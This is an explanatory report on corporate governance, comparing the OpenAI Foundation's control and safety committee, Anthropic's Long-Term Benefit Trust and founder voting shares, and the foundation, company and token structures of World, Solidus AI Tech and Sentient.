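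The dispute might instead go to the Foundation's full board. Its directors set out the committee's authority in a written consent of September 2024, so they could presumably narrow it, though they would have to notify California before any material change. Not For Private Gain described the consent as apparently non-public and called on OpenAI to release it. Without seeing it, outsiders cannot tell what vote the committee needs for a halt, or whether the full board can overrule one decision without changing the committee's powers.

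If the full board sided with the company, only the attorneys general would be well placed to intervene. A court would probably not decide a lawsuit before the release, so they would need an emergency order. They would also need to find out about the disagreement in time. The memorandum gives them quarterly meetings with senior company executives and twice-yearly meetings with members of one Foundation committee, but the 21-day notice covers changes to OpenAI's structure and headquarters, not model releases. Not For Private Gain therefore calls on the attorneys general to insist that the committee's reasons for important release decisions be recorded in writing at the time.

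### The dismissal of Sam Altman

The nonprofit's board has used its most drastic power once, when it dismissed Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023, stating that he had not been "consistently candid" with its members. Under the earlier structure, the nonprofit directly controlled the for-profit's management, and no investor had a vote that could block the decision.

Four days later OpenAI agreed to take Altman back. Nearly all of its employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, and investors had pressed for his return. Most of the directors who had removed him left the board, but Adam D'Angelo stayed and is still a director. According to Stokel-Walker, an independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, had prompted the dismissal.

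The board's dismissal of the chief executive showed that legal control was not enough to change who ran the company. Most of OpenAI's value depended on its employees, whom the board could not make stay and whom a rich partner was ready to hire. The episode is weak evidence about whether the board could stop a dangerous release, because no release was at issue.

The 2025 conditions might help in a similar crisis. The committee can now halt one model instead of dismissing the chief executive, which would be much easier for employees to accept. Its members can also cite a written rule that shareholders' interests do not count. This puts them in a firmer position than the directors in 2023, who gave the staff and the public little explanation.

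However, the conditions do not stop employees from resigning together or investors from refusing to provide more money. In June 2026, OpenAI filed confidential paperwork for a possible stock market listing, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). This may have raised the financial stakes, since a long halt just before a listing could cost employees and investors a great deal of money.

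### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, challenged its structure in court in 2024, suing first in a California state court and then in a federal one. He alleged that OpenAI and Altman had broken the founding agreement by putting profit ahead of safety, and he sought $150 billion. A jury rejected the case in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

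The jury found that Musk had sued too late. Its verdict left the structure in place but did not settle whether OpenAI had been faithful to its original purpose. The attorneys general have not settled that either. California relied on what OpenAI had told it when it agreed not to object, and it kept the right to act if that information turned out to be wrong.

The lawsuit did reveal documents about directors' and executives' outside interests. According to OpenAI Report Card, Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and D'Angelo held personal stakes in the chipmaker Cerebras when OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with it, about two months after the memorandum. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, is also chief executive of Sierra, an OpenAI business partner.

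OpenAI lists both D'Angelo and Taylor as independent directors. Under the memorandum, a majority of OpenAI Group's directors must be independent, meaning they have no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment. But the board itself decides who meets this test. These examples suggest that "independent" is a weaker assurance than it sounds, though an outside interest doesn't prove that a director acted improperly.

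### Nine directors on both boards

The Foundation has 11 directors, and nine of them also sit on OpenAI Group's board. OpenAI says the overlap is meant to avoid "fragmented governance" and keep the mission and commercial success advancing together. This argument has some merit, because a Foundation board of complete outsiders might know too little about the business to notice a problem, and two hostile boards could block each other.

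But the overlap also means that the nine directors largely appoint themselves, since most of the Foundation board members who vote on who should run OpenAI Group already run it. Not For Private Gain argues that if they are loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's appointment power becomes "effectively meaningless" as a protection for the mission. The power would then mainly protect the sitting directors from large shareholders such as Microsoft. The coalition cites a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, possibly to fend off an unsolicited takeover bid from Musk.

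The two directors who sit only on the Foundation's board are Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano. Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the Safety and Security Committee. Christiano helped develop the technique of training AI from human feedback while at OpenAI, and later founded the Alignment Research Center, which studies whether AI models could threaten their creators. He joined the board and the committee in September 2026. Both men can observe OpenAI Group's board meetings but cannot vote.

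The states had required a second Foundation-only director within a year of the restructuring, and Christiano was appointed about seven weeks before that deadline. California's memorandum refers to a "current" director, which could mean that someone already on the Foundation's board in 2025 should have given up their seat on the company's board. Delaware requires only that two directors serve solely on the Foundation's board. OpenAI Report Card dismisses the appointment as the bare minimum but accepts that it satisfied the requirement.

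On the day he joined the board, Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He added that the world should judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results". But he and Kolter have only two of the 11 votes. Four more directors would have to leave OpenAI Group's board before directors without a seat there formed a majority.

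Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit tax law, thinks the 2025 terms protect the mission better than the earlier proposals did. But she worries that with so many directors on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits", she told Stokel-Walker. That potential could sway even directors with no personal stake, because the Foundation's wealth depends on the company. If halting a model cut OpenAI Group's value by 10%, the Foundation would lose about $19 billion on paper, far more than the roughly $41 million it gave away in 2025. A director could sincerely believe that keeping the $19 billion would do more good than halting the model.

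The warrant adds to this temptation. It pays only if the share price rises more than tenfold, so it rewards very rapid growth but not steady success. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the committee's decisions about releasing models. The rule against considering stockholders' financial interests should exclude such reasoning, but the Foundation is itself a stockholder, and a director's motives are hard to prove.

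Other critics go further and question whether the nonprofit really controls OpenAI. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, called its control "illusory". Orson Aguilar, a leader of the coalition EyesOnOpenAI, asked whether the Foundation was "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk", in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*. But OpenAI calls the arrangement "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today" in *Built to benefit everyone*.

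Not For Private Gain takes a position between these two. It considers the restructuring contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission and regrets the loss of the profit caps and of nonprofit control over AGI, but it calls the result a substantial improvement on the plan of December 2024. That plan would have made the nonprofit a minority shareholder with no special control, running charitable programmes in areas such as health care and education. The nonprofit would have had no power over releases, and the attorneys general would have had almost no way to supervise the business through it.

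"Illusory" therefore seems too strong for the power to halt a release, which is in a contract that a state can ask a court to enforce. The word fits the appointment power better, at least while nine of the 11 directors sit on both boards. There is also little public evidence about how the committee works. Сизов reported that Kolter had not commented publicly on OpenAI's recent safety incidents by the time Christiano joined, and Aprill points out that companies like OpenAI do not have to disclose much about their governance.

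Not For Private Gain called for the Foundation to give the committee full-time staff and outside experts, because part-time directors cannot realistically oversee thousands of employees. It also called for a Foundation chief executive who was independent of the company, which would rule out Altman. OpenAI Report Card treats proper staffing of the committee as a requirement of the California memorandum, but the memorandum contains no such term. The services agreement lets the Foundation demand people and resources from OpenAI Group, so whether the committee has enough depends largely on what the Foundation's board asks for.

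## How does Anthropic's trust share power with founders and investors?

Anthropic also lets a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, choose most of its directors, but unlike the OpenAI Foundation, the trust has no financial stake in the company. The trust appoints and removes four of Anthropic's seven directors, as Stokel-Walker reported on 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic became a listed company. Seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters through their own company, and those votes normally decide the other three seats. Public shareholders get a financial stake but cannot outvote the founders.

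### Why Anthropic created the Trust

When Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023, it started from the problem that only stockholders can elect, remove or sue the directors of a public benefit corporation. Directors are therefore more likely to lose their seats for neglecting investors than for neglecting the public.

Anthropic argued that considering people who have no contract with the company matters more for AI than for most products, because much of the harm or benefit could fall on them. Customers can negotiate or refuse to buy, but someone who loses a job or suffers an attack because of AI has no such leverage over the developer. Anthropic wanted a new kind of stockholder whose votes would give most directors a reason to consider these people.

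Anthropic meant the Trust to intervene in extreme situations, for instance to ensure that leaders carefully test future models for catastrophic risks instead of racing to be first to market. It did not expect the Trust to intervene in ordinary business.

Anthropic called the Trust an experiment that it was not yet ready to recommend to others, and it phased in the Trust's power. The Trust could at first elect one of five directors, then two and then three as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. This schedule is described in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, lawyers who helped to draft the arrangement. The board now has seven seats, and the Trust can fill four of them.

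### Votes without wealth

The Trust's power comes from a single Class T share. According to Anthropic's prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), this share lets the Trust elect and remove a majority of the board. It carries no vote on other general stockholder matters and no economic rights. The Trust is a purpose trust under Delaware law. Its purpose, like the one in Anthropic's charter, is to build and maintain advanced AI responsibly so that humanity benefits in the long run. It has seats for five trustees, who are supposed to have no financial interest in the company.

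KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, put Anthropic's expected value at $1.5 trillion. The Trust would lose nothing if halting a model reduced that figure, so it avoids a temptation that the OpenAI Foundation's directors face.

The disadvantage is that the Trust depends on Anthropic for resources. A foundation with a large stake can sell shares to pay for its own staff and lawyers. The trustees instead have an agreement that lets them ask Anthropic for any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose. Morley and colleagues explain that Anthropic may refuse some requests, for example to protect confidential customer information or to avoid clearly unreasonable expense.

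The public also has no obvious way to enforce the Trust's purpose. The trust agreement lets Anthropic enforce it, as well as groups of stockholders who have held enough of the company's equity for long enough, but these are the parties whose influence the Trust is supposed to balance. The attorneys general of California and Delaware can use charity law against the OpenAI Foundation, whereas Anthropic's Trust relies on Delaware's statute for noncharitable trusts.

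Anthropic has a pool of shares for public causes, but the Trust does not own it. In October 2026 the company committed 5% of its shares, worth $75 billion at the expected valuation, to a new Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the board may add another 2% for every 50% increase in the company's value above a set baseline.

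The Fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, which makes it easier to switch between charitable donations and other kinds of payment. It also means Anthropic ultimately decides how to spend the money. An independent foundation with the same shares could fund work that Anthropic disliked.

### The founders' company

Anthropic's leaders had no extra votes before the offering, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans supervoting shares for its founders* that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, owned only about 2% of the company. In September 2026 Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve a new class of stock that would let the founders collectively control most corporate votes.

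A company called Founder LLC holds the single Class F share. Its members are Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela, Christopher Olah, Jack Clark, Sam McCandlish, Tom Brown and Jared Kaplan. *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) reports that any four of them can decide how to vote the share. Benjamin Mann is not a member, although the prospectus acknowledges that people often call him a co-founder.

The founders' Class F shares always carry 50.1% of the general vote, however many shares Anthropic issues. These shares have no economic rights, but the founders also own Class A shares, the kind the public can buy. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each founder has about 240 million Class A shares and that the Public Benefit Fund's 5% is 846.8 million shares. Those figures imply that the seven founders together own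 roughly 10% of Anthropic. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would reduce their combined stake to about 2% without changing their 50.1% of the vote.

If the founders cannot reach a majority, Class F's votes are split in the same proportion as those of the public Class A holders. For example, if Class A holders split 60% to 40% on a proposal, Class F does too, so the public holders decide the outcome.

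Class F ends once Founder LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. Until then, a majority of the continuing founders controls it (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). If four founders left, two of the remaining three could control 50.1% of the vote in a company worth more than a trillion dollars.

Anthropic justifies the founders' control by saying that the seven are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission." Their control protects the mission from investors who care only about profit. But it equally protects the founders' commercial judgment, because public stockholders cannot replace them if that judgment turns out to be poor.

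Anthropic has also planned for the founders' departure. According to KSL, once Class F is gone, the board will divide into three groups of similar size, with directors serving three-year terms. A hostile buyer of the public shares would then need several elections to replace the directors stockholders choose, and would still face a majority chosen by the Trust. Class T does not expire. If someone with no commitment to the mission obtained it, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions.

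### Who must agree to each decision?

Anthropic filed the prospectus on 26 October 2026. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the company had amended the filing by 3 November, adding third-quarter results and new text on AI safety. Stokel-Walker described the same division of votes on the day of the listing.

The table combines the reported terms with Delaware's default rules for mergers and charter changes. Anthropic's charter can add further requirements. In particular, employees other than the founders receive Class E stock, which votes only on limited matters. Before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that this stock would break ties on some corporate issues.

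| Decision | Who must agree | What the others can do |
|---|---|---|
| Electing or removing the four Class T directors | The Trust | Founders and investors have no vote |
| Electing the other three directors | Founder LLC, or the Class A holders if the founders are deadlocked | The Trust has no vote |
| Merging with another company | The board, then stockholders with a majority of the votes | The Trust's four directors can block it on the board; the founders can block it in the stockholder vote |
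| Changing the charter | The board, then stockholders with a majority of the votes | The same blocks apply; the Trust normally gets a separate vote if the change would weaken Class T |
| Abolishing the Trust's powers | The Trust and the stockholders, or enough other parties to override the Trust | The threshold for an override is uncertain, as explained below |
| Releasing a model | Management, under the board's supervision | Trustees can give advice or replace their directors; stockholders have no direct vote |

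The founders can veto mergers and charter changes directly, while the Trust has to rely on the directors it appoints. Those directors owe their duties to the company, so they may disagree with the trustees. The trustees can then remove them, but only if they learn of the disagreement in time.

### Can stockholders override the Trust?

The 2023 terms allowed a supermajority of stockholders to change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this a "failsafe". It reasoned that a new kind of institution would probably need corrections, and that investors should have some protection if the trustees behaved badly. The required supermajority was to grow as the Trust gained power, because by then Anthropic would have more experience and the stakes would be higher. Neither Anthropic's announcement nor the lawyers' account gave the percentages.

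The trustees and the stockholders could also make major changes by agreement, as could the trustees and the directors until the Trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board. The second option should have lapsed now that the Trust fills four of seven seats.

The charter in force shortly before the offering contained no way to override the Trust. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, found that converting the Trust's stock into ordinary shares required both the Trust's own consent and a supermajority of several classes of stock. Any way to dismantle the Trust without its consent therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

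Some form of override seems to have survived the offering. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees can overrule the Trust if they act together. Stokel-Walker reports that changing the structure needs substantial agreement from several parties. Neither Mowshowitz's list of main findings nor Stokel-Walker's article gives a threshold, so it is uncertain whether the founders and employees have replaced the 2023 supermajority or can act alongside it.

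The founders' 50.1% of general votes changes who could use an override, which in 2023 was mainly a safeguard for investors. If a supermajority now counts all general votes, investors cannot reach it without the founders, who could not reach it alone either. At a hypothetical threshold of 75%, the founders would need about half of the remaining votes.

If Mowshowitz is right, the employees are an important check on the founders. They might refuse to weaken the Trust if they thought the founders were being reckless. But many would also have money at stake, and OpenAI's staff overwhelmingly backed their chief executive against the board in 2023. Anthropic's employees could respond differently to a dispute about safety, though they have not yet faced one of this kind.

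### What if the trustees think a model is unsafe?

If the trustees learned that Anthropic was about to release a model they considered dangerous, they could not order it to stop. Popular AI notes that the prospectus explicitly denies the Trust and its trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. The trustees can advise the board, and they can replace the four Class T directors if those directors ignore the advice. The new directors could then outvote the other three and tell management to withhold the model, or even dismiss the chief executive.

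The founders could not undo this by electing different directors, because they control only three seats. They would have to override the Trust, so on paper the trustees can win a dispute unless the founders get enough support for an override.

The trustees would need to act quickly to stop a model's release, because replacing directors could take longer than releasing the model. They would also need to know about the problem. According to loops, Anthropic must notify the Trust before certain major actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares. The examples loops gives don't include ordinary product releases, so the trustees might have to ask for information about them.

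It is also unclear who at Anthropic makes the final decision on a release. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen an explicit requirement to defer to the board. The board has a safety and risk committee, made up of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The Trust fills both their seats, so its influence may be strongest on that committee. The clearest difference from OpenAI is that OpenAI's safety committee has a contractual right to halt a release, while Anthropic's trustees have to work through other people.

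### Who chooses the trustees?

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, but they must first seek and consider the views of Anthropic's directors and chief executive. This does not give the company a veto, but it does give it regular influence over a body that is supposed to be independent.

Frazier calls the choice of five people for this role "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." He thinks the founders' involvement in choosing the first trustees could help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. The one-year terms let trustees replace a colleague who performs badly, but they also make it easy to drop one who often disagrees with the others.

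In October 2026, the Trust had four trustees and one empty seat. Its chair, the global health leader Neil Buddy Shah, was the only one of the original five still serving. The other trustees were Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. The original trustees who had left include Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

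None of the four trustees is known mainly for work on AI safety, although Anthropic lists that field first among the kinds of expertise trustees should have. Mowshowitz says the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Experience of running institutions helps trustees choose directors, and they do not need to evaluate models themselves. But they need to recognise when a director is handling a safety problem badly, and without a specialist among them they would depend more on Anthropic's account of the risks.

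The trust agreement would show whether there are further rules for choosing trustees. Loops points out that a separate voting agreement might even bind the Trust to appoint directors in certain ways. Neither document had been published as of early October, and loops argues that Anthropic should release both because its stated purpose is to benefit humanity.

### How has the Trust used its power?

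The Trust's visible actions have been board appointments. It named Narasimhan in April 2026, and it also fills the seats held by Liddell and Reed Hastings, the Netflix co-founder who is now the lead independent director. These appointments show that the Trust can put experienced outsiders on the board, but they are weak evidence that it would oppose the founders, who may well have welcomed all three. There is no publicly known case of the trustees removing a director or stopping a decision.

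A vacancy has also weakened the Trust's position. Jay Kreps, who held its fourth board seat, resigned in May 2026, and the Trust had not replaced him by early October. That left three directors elected by the Trust and three elected by stockholders. Under the charter then in force, Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. So for at least four months, the Trust's directors could not outvote the others, even though the Trust had the right to elect a majority.

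Anthropic prepared the founders' 50.1% during those months. Nothing public suggests that the directors disagreed about it, and Amodei's personal interest might have prevented him from breaking a tie on it. Still, the trustees could have restored their majority at any time by filling the seat.

Because the Trust controls most board seats, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules and does not need a fully independent committee to nominate directors. KSL reports that Anthropic used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and a member of Founder LLC, on that committee.

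## How does a group with all three entities work?

OpenAI and Anthropic each pair a for-profit company with one other body. World, the identity project that Sam Altman, Alex Blania and Max Novendstern co-founded, also has a token issuer. World builds proof-of-personhood technology rather than large AI models. Proof of personhood is evidence that an online account belongs to a unique living human, not a bot. A device called an Orb scans a person's irises and generates a World ID, which they can use on services such as Zoom and Tinder. More than 18 million people had received a World ID this way by July 2026, according to The Block's *World Foundation raises $52.5 million in WLD token sale with one-year lockup* (2026).

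An operating company, Tools for Humanity, develops the technology and makes the Orbs. World Foundation holds the core intellectual property and oversees the network. Its subsidiary, World Assets Limited, distributes the token, which trades as WLD.

### Who runs each entity?

Tools for Humanity is a Delaware corporation headquartered in San Francisco, with a German subsidiary, according to WorldDAO's *Governance*, which reproduces an early version of World's white paper. Blania is the chief executive, and Fortune (2024) described Altman as the chair. The Foundation's public description of the project does not name the company's other directors.

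World Foundation, established in October 2022, is a Cayman Islands foundation company without members, so nobody owns it. The early white paper's reasons for this choice include limited liability, tax efficiency and the option of letting token holders or World ID holders instruct the directors later.

The Foundation has four directors. World Foundation names Chris Waclawek, Phillip Sippl and Weinberger Ventures GmbH, a company that acts through its sole director, Pascal Weinberger. It describes the fourth only as a professional director based in the Cayman Islands. Biometric Update's *World rebrand comes with governance shuffle, promise of decentralized ownership* listed the same four in October 2024.

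Neither Altman nor Blania is among the named directors of World's foundation, so World has less visible overlap than OpenAI, where nine of the OpenAI Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. But World's foundation does not explain in its description who appoints its directors, so the founders may still have chosen them. Biometric Update noted that the business database Crunchbase lists Waclawek as an executive at Worldcoin, the project's former name. It also complained that nobody on the board had demonstrable expertise in ethics or governance.

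World Assets is a British Virgin Islands (BVI) company. The Foundation is its sole member and sole director, so World Assets has no board of its own, and the Foundation's four directors decide on its token sales. The extra entity may limit liability, but it does not add a second group of people who could question a sale.

Published accounts of World Assets conflict. LCX's *MiCA White Paper Worldcoin(WLD)* (2025), a disclosure document from a Liechtenstein crypto exchange, places the company in the Cayman Islands and names Altman and Blania as its managers. If so, the two founders would be running the token issuer directly. The later *Worldcoin(WLD) Whitepaper* (2025), from the exchange OKX, agrees with the Foundation and gives a BVI company number, 2113558. The Foundation's version is probably correct, since it is better placed than an exchange to know who directs its own subsidiary. However,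 OKX took its information about the issuer solely from public sources, so it may not independently confirm the Foundation's account. An extract from the BVI company register would be better evidence than either document.

### Who pays whom?

World raises money through Tools for Humanity, which sells shares, and through the Foundation and its subsidiary, which sell WLD tokens. The Block puts the totals at roughly $240 million from shares and $252.5 million from tokens, so token buyers have now supplied slightly more than shareholders.

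The Foundation pays its costs in WLD tokens "where feasible" and is trying to increase the share it pays this way, according to Crowdfund Insider's *World Foundation Remains Focused on Building WLD-Native Economy Across World Protocol*. It also wants businesses that use World ID to eventually pay for it. The table shows the main payments.

| Who pays | Who receives | Form of payment | In return for |
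|---|---|---|---|
| Venture investors | Tools for Humanity | Cash | Shares |
| Token buyers | World Assets or the Foundation | Cash | WLD |
| World Assets | Eligible people who verify at an Orb | WLD | Joining the network |
| The Foundation | Orb operators and grant recipients | WLD where feasible | Verifying people and building on the network |
| The Foundation | Tools for Humanity | WLD, at least since the first such payment | Software, hardware and help with operations |
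| Applications that use World ID | The protocol and issuers of credentials | Fees, under the announced business model | Confirmation that a user is human |

Shareholders in Tools for Humanity also have a claim on the tokens. According to OKX's document, 75% of the original supply of 10 billion WLD goes to the community, 13.5% to investors in Tools for Humanity, 9.8% to its initial development team and 1.7% to the company's reserve. Kraken, a third exchange, gives the same percentages.

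The investors' part comes to 1.35 billion WLD. At the July 2026 price of about $0.37, that would be worth about $500 million, or twice what they had paid for their shares. They could not have sold it all at that price, and their tokens became available only in stages. Still, they stand to gain whether World's value ends up in the company or in the token, while someone who buys only WLD loses out if most of it ends up in the company.

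### The July 2026 token sale

On 24 July 2026, World Foundation (2026) announced that it had raised an "initial" $52.5 million by selling WLD. The investment firm Pantera Capital led the purchase. Bain Capital Crypto, Selini Capital, Susquehanna Crypto and Eightco, a listed company that holds WLD as its main crypto asset, also took part. The buyers cannot sell these tokens for 12 months.

The announcement names only the Foundation as the fundraiser, but World Assets may have been the seller, as it was in two earlier deals. In May 2025 it sold 117 million WLD for $135 million to venture capital firms including Andreessen Horowitz and Bain Capital Crypto, according to FXStreet (2025). In March 2026 it sold another $65 million worth to four private buyers at an average of $0.2719 per token, according to The Defiant's *World Foundation Completes $65 Million Worldcoin Token Sale* (2026). At that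 price, it sold about 239 million WLD, twice as many as in 2025 for less than half the money, which shows how heavily the Foundation's budget depends on the token's price.

The Foundation did not announce how many tokens it sold in July, but Eightco's holdings can be used to estimate the number. Eightco reported 283,452,700 WLD shortly before the sale, and Eightco (2026) reported 301,971,219 shortly after it. The difference, 18,518,519 WLD, is exactly what $5 million would buy at $0.27 each. Other combinations of price and payment would give the same number, so these terms are only a guess. If they are right, Eightco paid about a quarter less than the market price, perhaps as compensation for the lockup.

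If every buyer paid $0.27, the Foundation's side sold about 194 million WLD, or nearly 2% of the total supply. At the full market price, it would have sold about 142 million.

The buyers acquired tokens that they can use in World's network and can sell once the lockup ends. They may also get a say in how the network is run if the Foundation introduces token voting. But a Foundation spokesperson confirmed to The Block that they did not acquire shares in Tools for Humanity. World Foundation's *Risk Disclosure Statement* (2025) adds that WLD gives no ownership of any entity and no right to dividends.

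The token gives holders no right to redeem it, claim repayment or claim underlying assets, according to *White paper drafted under the European Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (EU) 2023/1114* (2025), a disclosure document by the German compliance firm Crypto Risk Metrics.

The lockup also exposes buyers to dilution. Eightco reported that about 2.9 million new WLD were entering circulation each day from 24 July, down from 5.1 million. Even at the lower rate, more than a billion tokens would enter circulation before the July buyers could sell, about 30% of the roughly 3.5 billion then in circulation, judging by the market value The Block reported. Demand would have to grow considerably to keep the price steady.

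Eightco is not wholly independent of World Foundation. In September 2025 the Foundation took part in a $270 million private placement of Eightco's securities, which paid for Eightco's plan to accumulate WLD, according to Lucosky Brookman, the law firm that represented the placement agent. Less than a year later, Eightco bought WLD from the Foundation's side. The sums they paid each other are not public, so it is unclear how much of the Foundation's money came back to it. Eightco's purchase is still weaker evidence of outside demand than a purchase by a firm the Foundation had never funded.

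### The payment to Tools for Humanity

Crowdfund Insider reported that the Foundation transferred 93.7 million WLD to Tools for Humanity for reaching several milestones during 2025. This was reportedly the first time the company had received WLD for its services. The milestones included launching Orbs in new markets, completing a new Orb design and its manufacturing pipeline, and passing a target for monthly verified users. Others involved partnerships with the games companies Mythical Games and Razer.

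The report gives no dollar value for the payment. The tokens would be worth about $25 million at the average price in the March 2026 sale, about $35 million at the July price, and $108 million at the May 2025 sale price of about $1.15.

Because the price moved so much, it matters whether the contract fixed the payment in tokens or in dollars. If the Foundation had agreed to pay $30 million, it would have needed 26 million WLD from its treasury at the May 2025 price but 110 million at the March 2026 price. If it had agreed to pay a fixed number of tokens, Tools for Humanity would have borne the loss from the falling price. Crowdfund Insider does not report which method they used.

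Paying in tokens saves the Foundation's cash, but Tools for Humanity still has to pay most of its bills in ordinary money. It can sell the WLD, which puts downward pressure on the price, or keep it and rely on other income. If it keeps the 93.7 million WLD, which is more than half the size of its original reserve of 170 million, it has a larger stake in the token's price than before.

The rule that limits how some Cayman foundations pay profits to members offers little protection here, because this foundation has no members and Tools for Humanity therefore cannot be one. The main safeguard is the directors' judgment of whether the work was worth the price, which outsiders could not check without seeing the contract. The choice of milestones also matters, since a payment for reaching a certain number of users rewards growth even if privacy or accuracy suffers.

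Some of the cash from token sales probably also reaches Tools for Humanity. The Foundation said the March 2026 sale would fund the manufacture of Orbs, and it relies on the company to make them. But the company has no automatic right to this money. It laid off staff in June 2026, according to The Paypers (2026), a month before the Foundation announced its $52.5 million. If one company had employed the staff and sold the tokens, its managers could have used the proceeds for salaries. Because the entities are separate, the Foundation needs its own reason to pay the company, such as a contract for new work.

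### From parent company to contributor

Fortune (2023) reported in May that Tools for Humanity managed the Worldcoin project and planned eventually to pass control to a nonprofit foundation. World, as the project is now called, says the company transferred the protocol to the Foundation before the token launched in July 2023. In February 2024, Fortune still described Tools for Humanity as Worldcoin's "parent company". When the project changed its name in October 2024, the company asked to be credited as a "contributor" instead, according to Biometric Update.

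World says it makes the distinction because an independent foundation now looks after the protocol. The new term also suits World's promise of a network that everyone will own, which would sound odd from the subsidiary of a venture-backed company. The distinction may also have legal advantages, since Tools for Humanity can respond to claims from token buyers or users by arguing that it only supplied services to the entity responsible. Miles Jennings of a16z crypto has described how US securities law encouraged founders to distance themselves from their tokens in this way, though there is no direct evidence that this was World's motive.

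The change of name does not itself alter anyone's rights. A parent company normally owns most of another company's shares or controls its board. Tools for Humanity does not own World Assets, and it cannot own shares in the Foundation because the Foundation has none. The term "parent company" was therefore already misleading about ownership in 2024, though it could still be accurate about control if the company's founders were able to choose the Foundation's directors.

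The transfer of assets had more legal effect than the change of name. Tools for Humanity gave the Foundation its patents on the Orb and now makes the device under a limited licence from the Foundation. The Foundation also took on responsibility for the personal data that Orbs collect, and it can let other manufacturers connect their own Orbs to the network. The directors of Tools for Humanity owe their duties to their own company and its stockholders, so they may bargain for a high price when the Foundation wants something built.

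In practice, the Foundation still depends heavily on its supplier, Tools for Humanity. The Foundation acknowledges in its risk statement that the project's success depends on producing and maintaining Orbs, and that it relies on Tools for Humanity to manufacture and distribute them. The company also owns and operates World App, the main channel through which people receive WLD. If Tools for Humanity doubled its prices, the Foundation could refuse to pay and license another manufacturer. But the new manufacturer would need time to build a factory and find suppliers, and millions of users would still have World App on their phones.

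The Foundation has less direct power over the company than the OpenAI Foundation has over OpenAI. World describes the governance of the two entities as separate, so the Foundation has to rely on contracts, licences and payments instead of appointing the company's directors. Calling the company a "contributor" is technically defensible, but it understates the company's role, since it makes the hardware and runs the main app. In July 2026, The Paypers still described World as "operated by" Tools for Humanity.

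### Solidus AI Tech and Sentient

World's structure is unusually elaborate for an identity project, but some AI developers also combine a foundation, an operating company and a token. Solidus AI Tech, which provides technology infrastructure and software, names all three entities in AITECH Cloud Network's *Corporate Structure*. Sentient develops open-source AI models and software that coordinates AI agents. Sentient Foundation (2026) announced its launch as a nonprofit working alongside Sentient Labs, but its press release does not mention the issuer of Sentient's token, SENT.

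EU law requires a token's formal disclosure document to give the issuer's legal form, registered address, managers and any parent company, according to ESMA, the EU's securities regulator. A web page or press release does not have to include all this, and a developer may publish the missing details elsewhere. The table compares the two announcements with these requirements and adds some questions about control.

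| | Solidus AI Tech | Sentient |
|---|---|---|
| Operating company | Solidus AI Tech Digital, in Dubai | Sentient Labs; **not stated:** legal form and location |
| Foundation | AITECH Cloud Network Foundation, in Panama | Sentient Foundation, a nonprofit; **not stated:** legal form and place of registration |
| Token issuer | Solidus AI Tech Inc., in Panama, which issues the ACN token, formerly called AITECH | **Not stated** |
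| Directors | **Not stated** for any entity | **Not stated** for either entity |
| Owners or parent company | **Not stated** | **Not stated** |
| Owner of the intellectual property | **Not stated:** different entities may own different parts | **Not stated** |
| Foundation's power over the operating company | **Not stated** | **Not stated** |

Solidus says its Dubai company builds and runs the technology but does not issue the token or publish the token's white paper. A buyer with a complaint about the white paper therefore knows to start with the Panama issuer. However, Solidus's page does not show whether the issuer owns anything valuable. If the Dubai company owns the software and earns the revenue, the issuer might have few assets to pay a claim.

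The page also states that nothing on it should be read as creating joint liability between the entities. This may discourage customers from assuming that the whole group is liable for every contract. But a published notice would not stop a court from piercing the corporate veil if the group had abused the separation.

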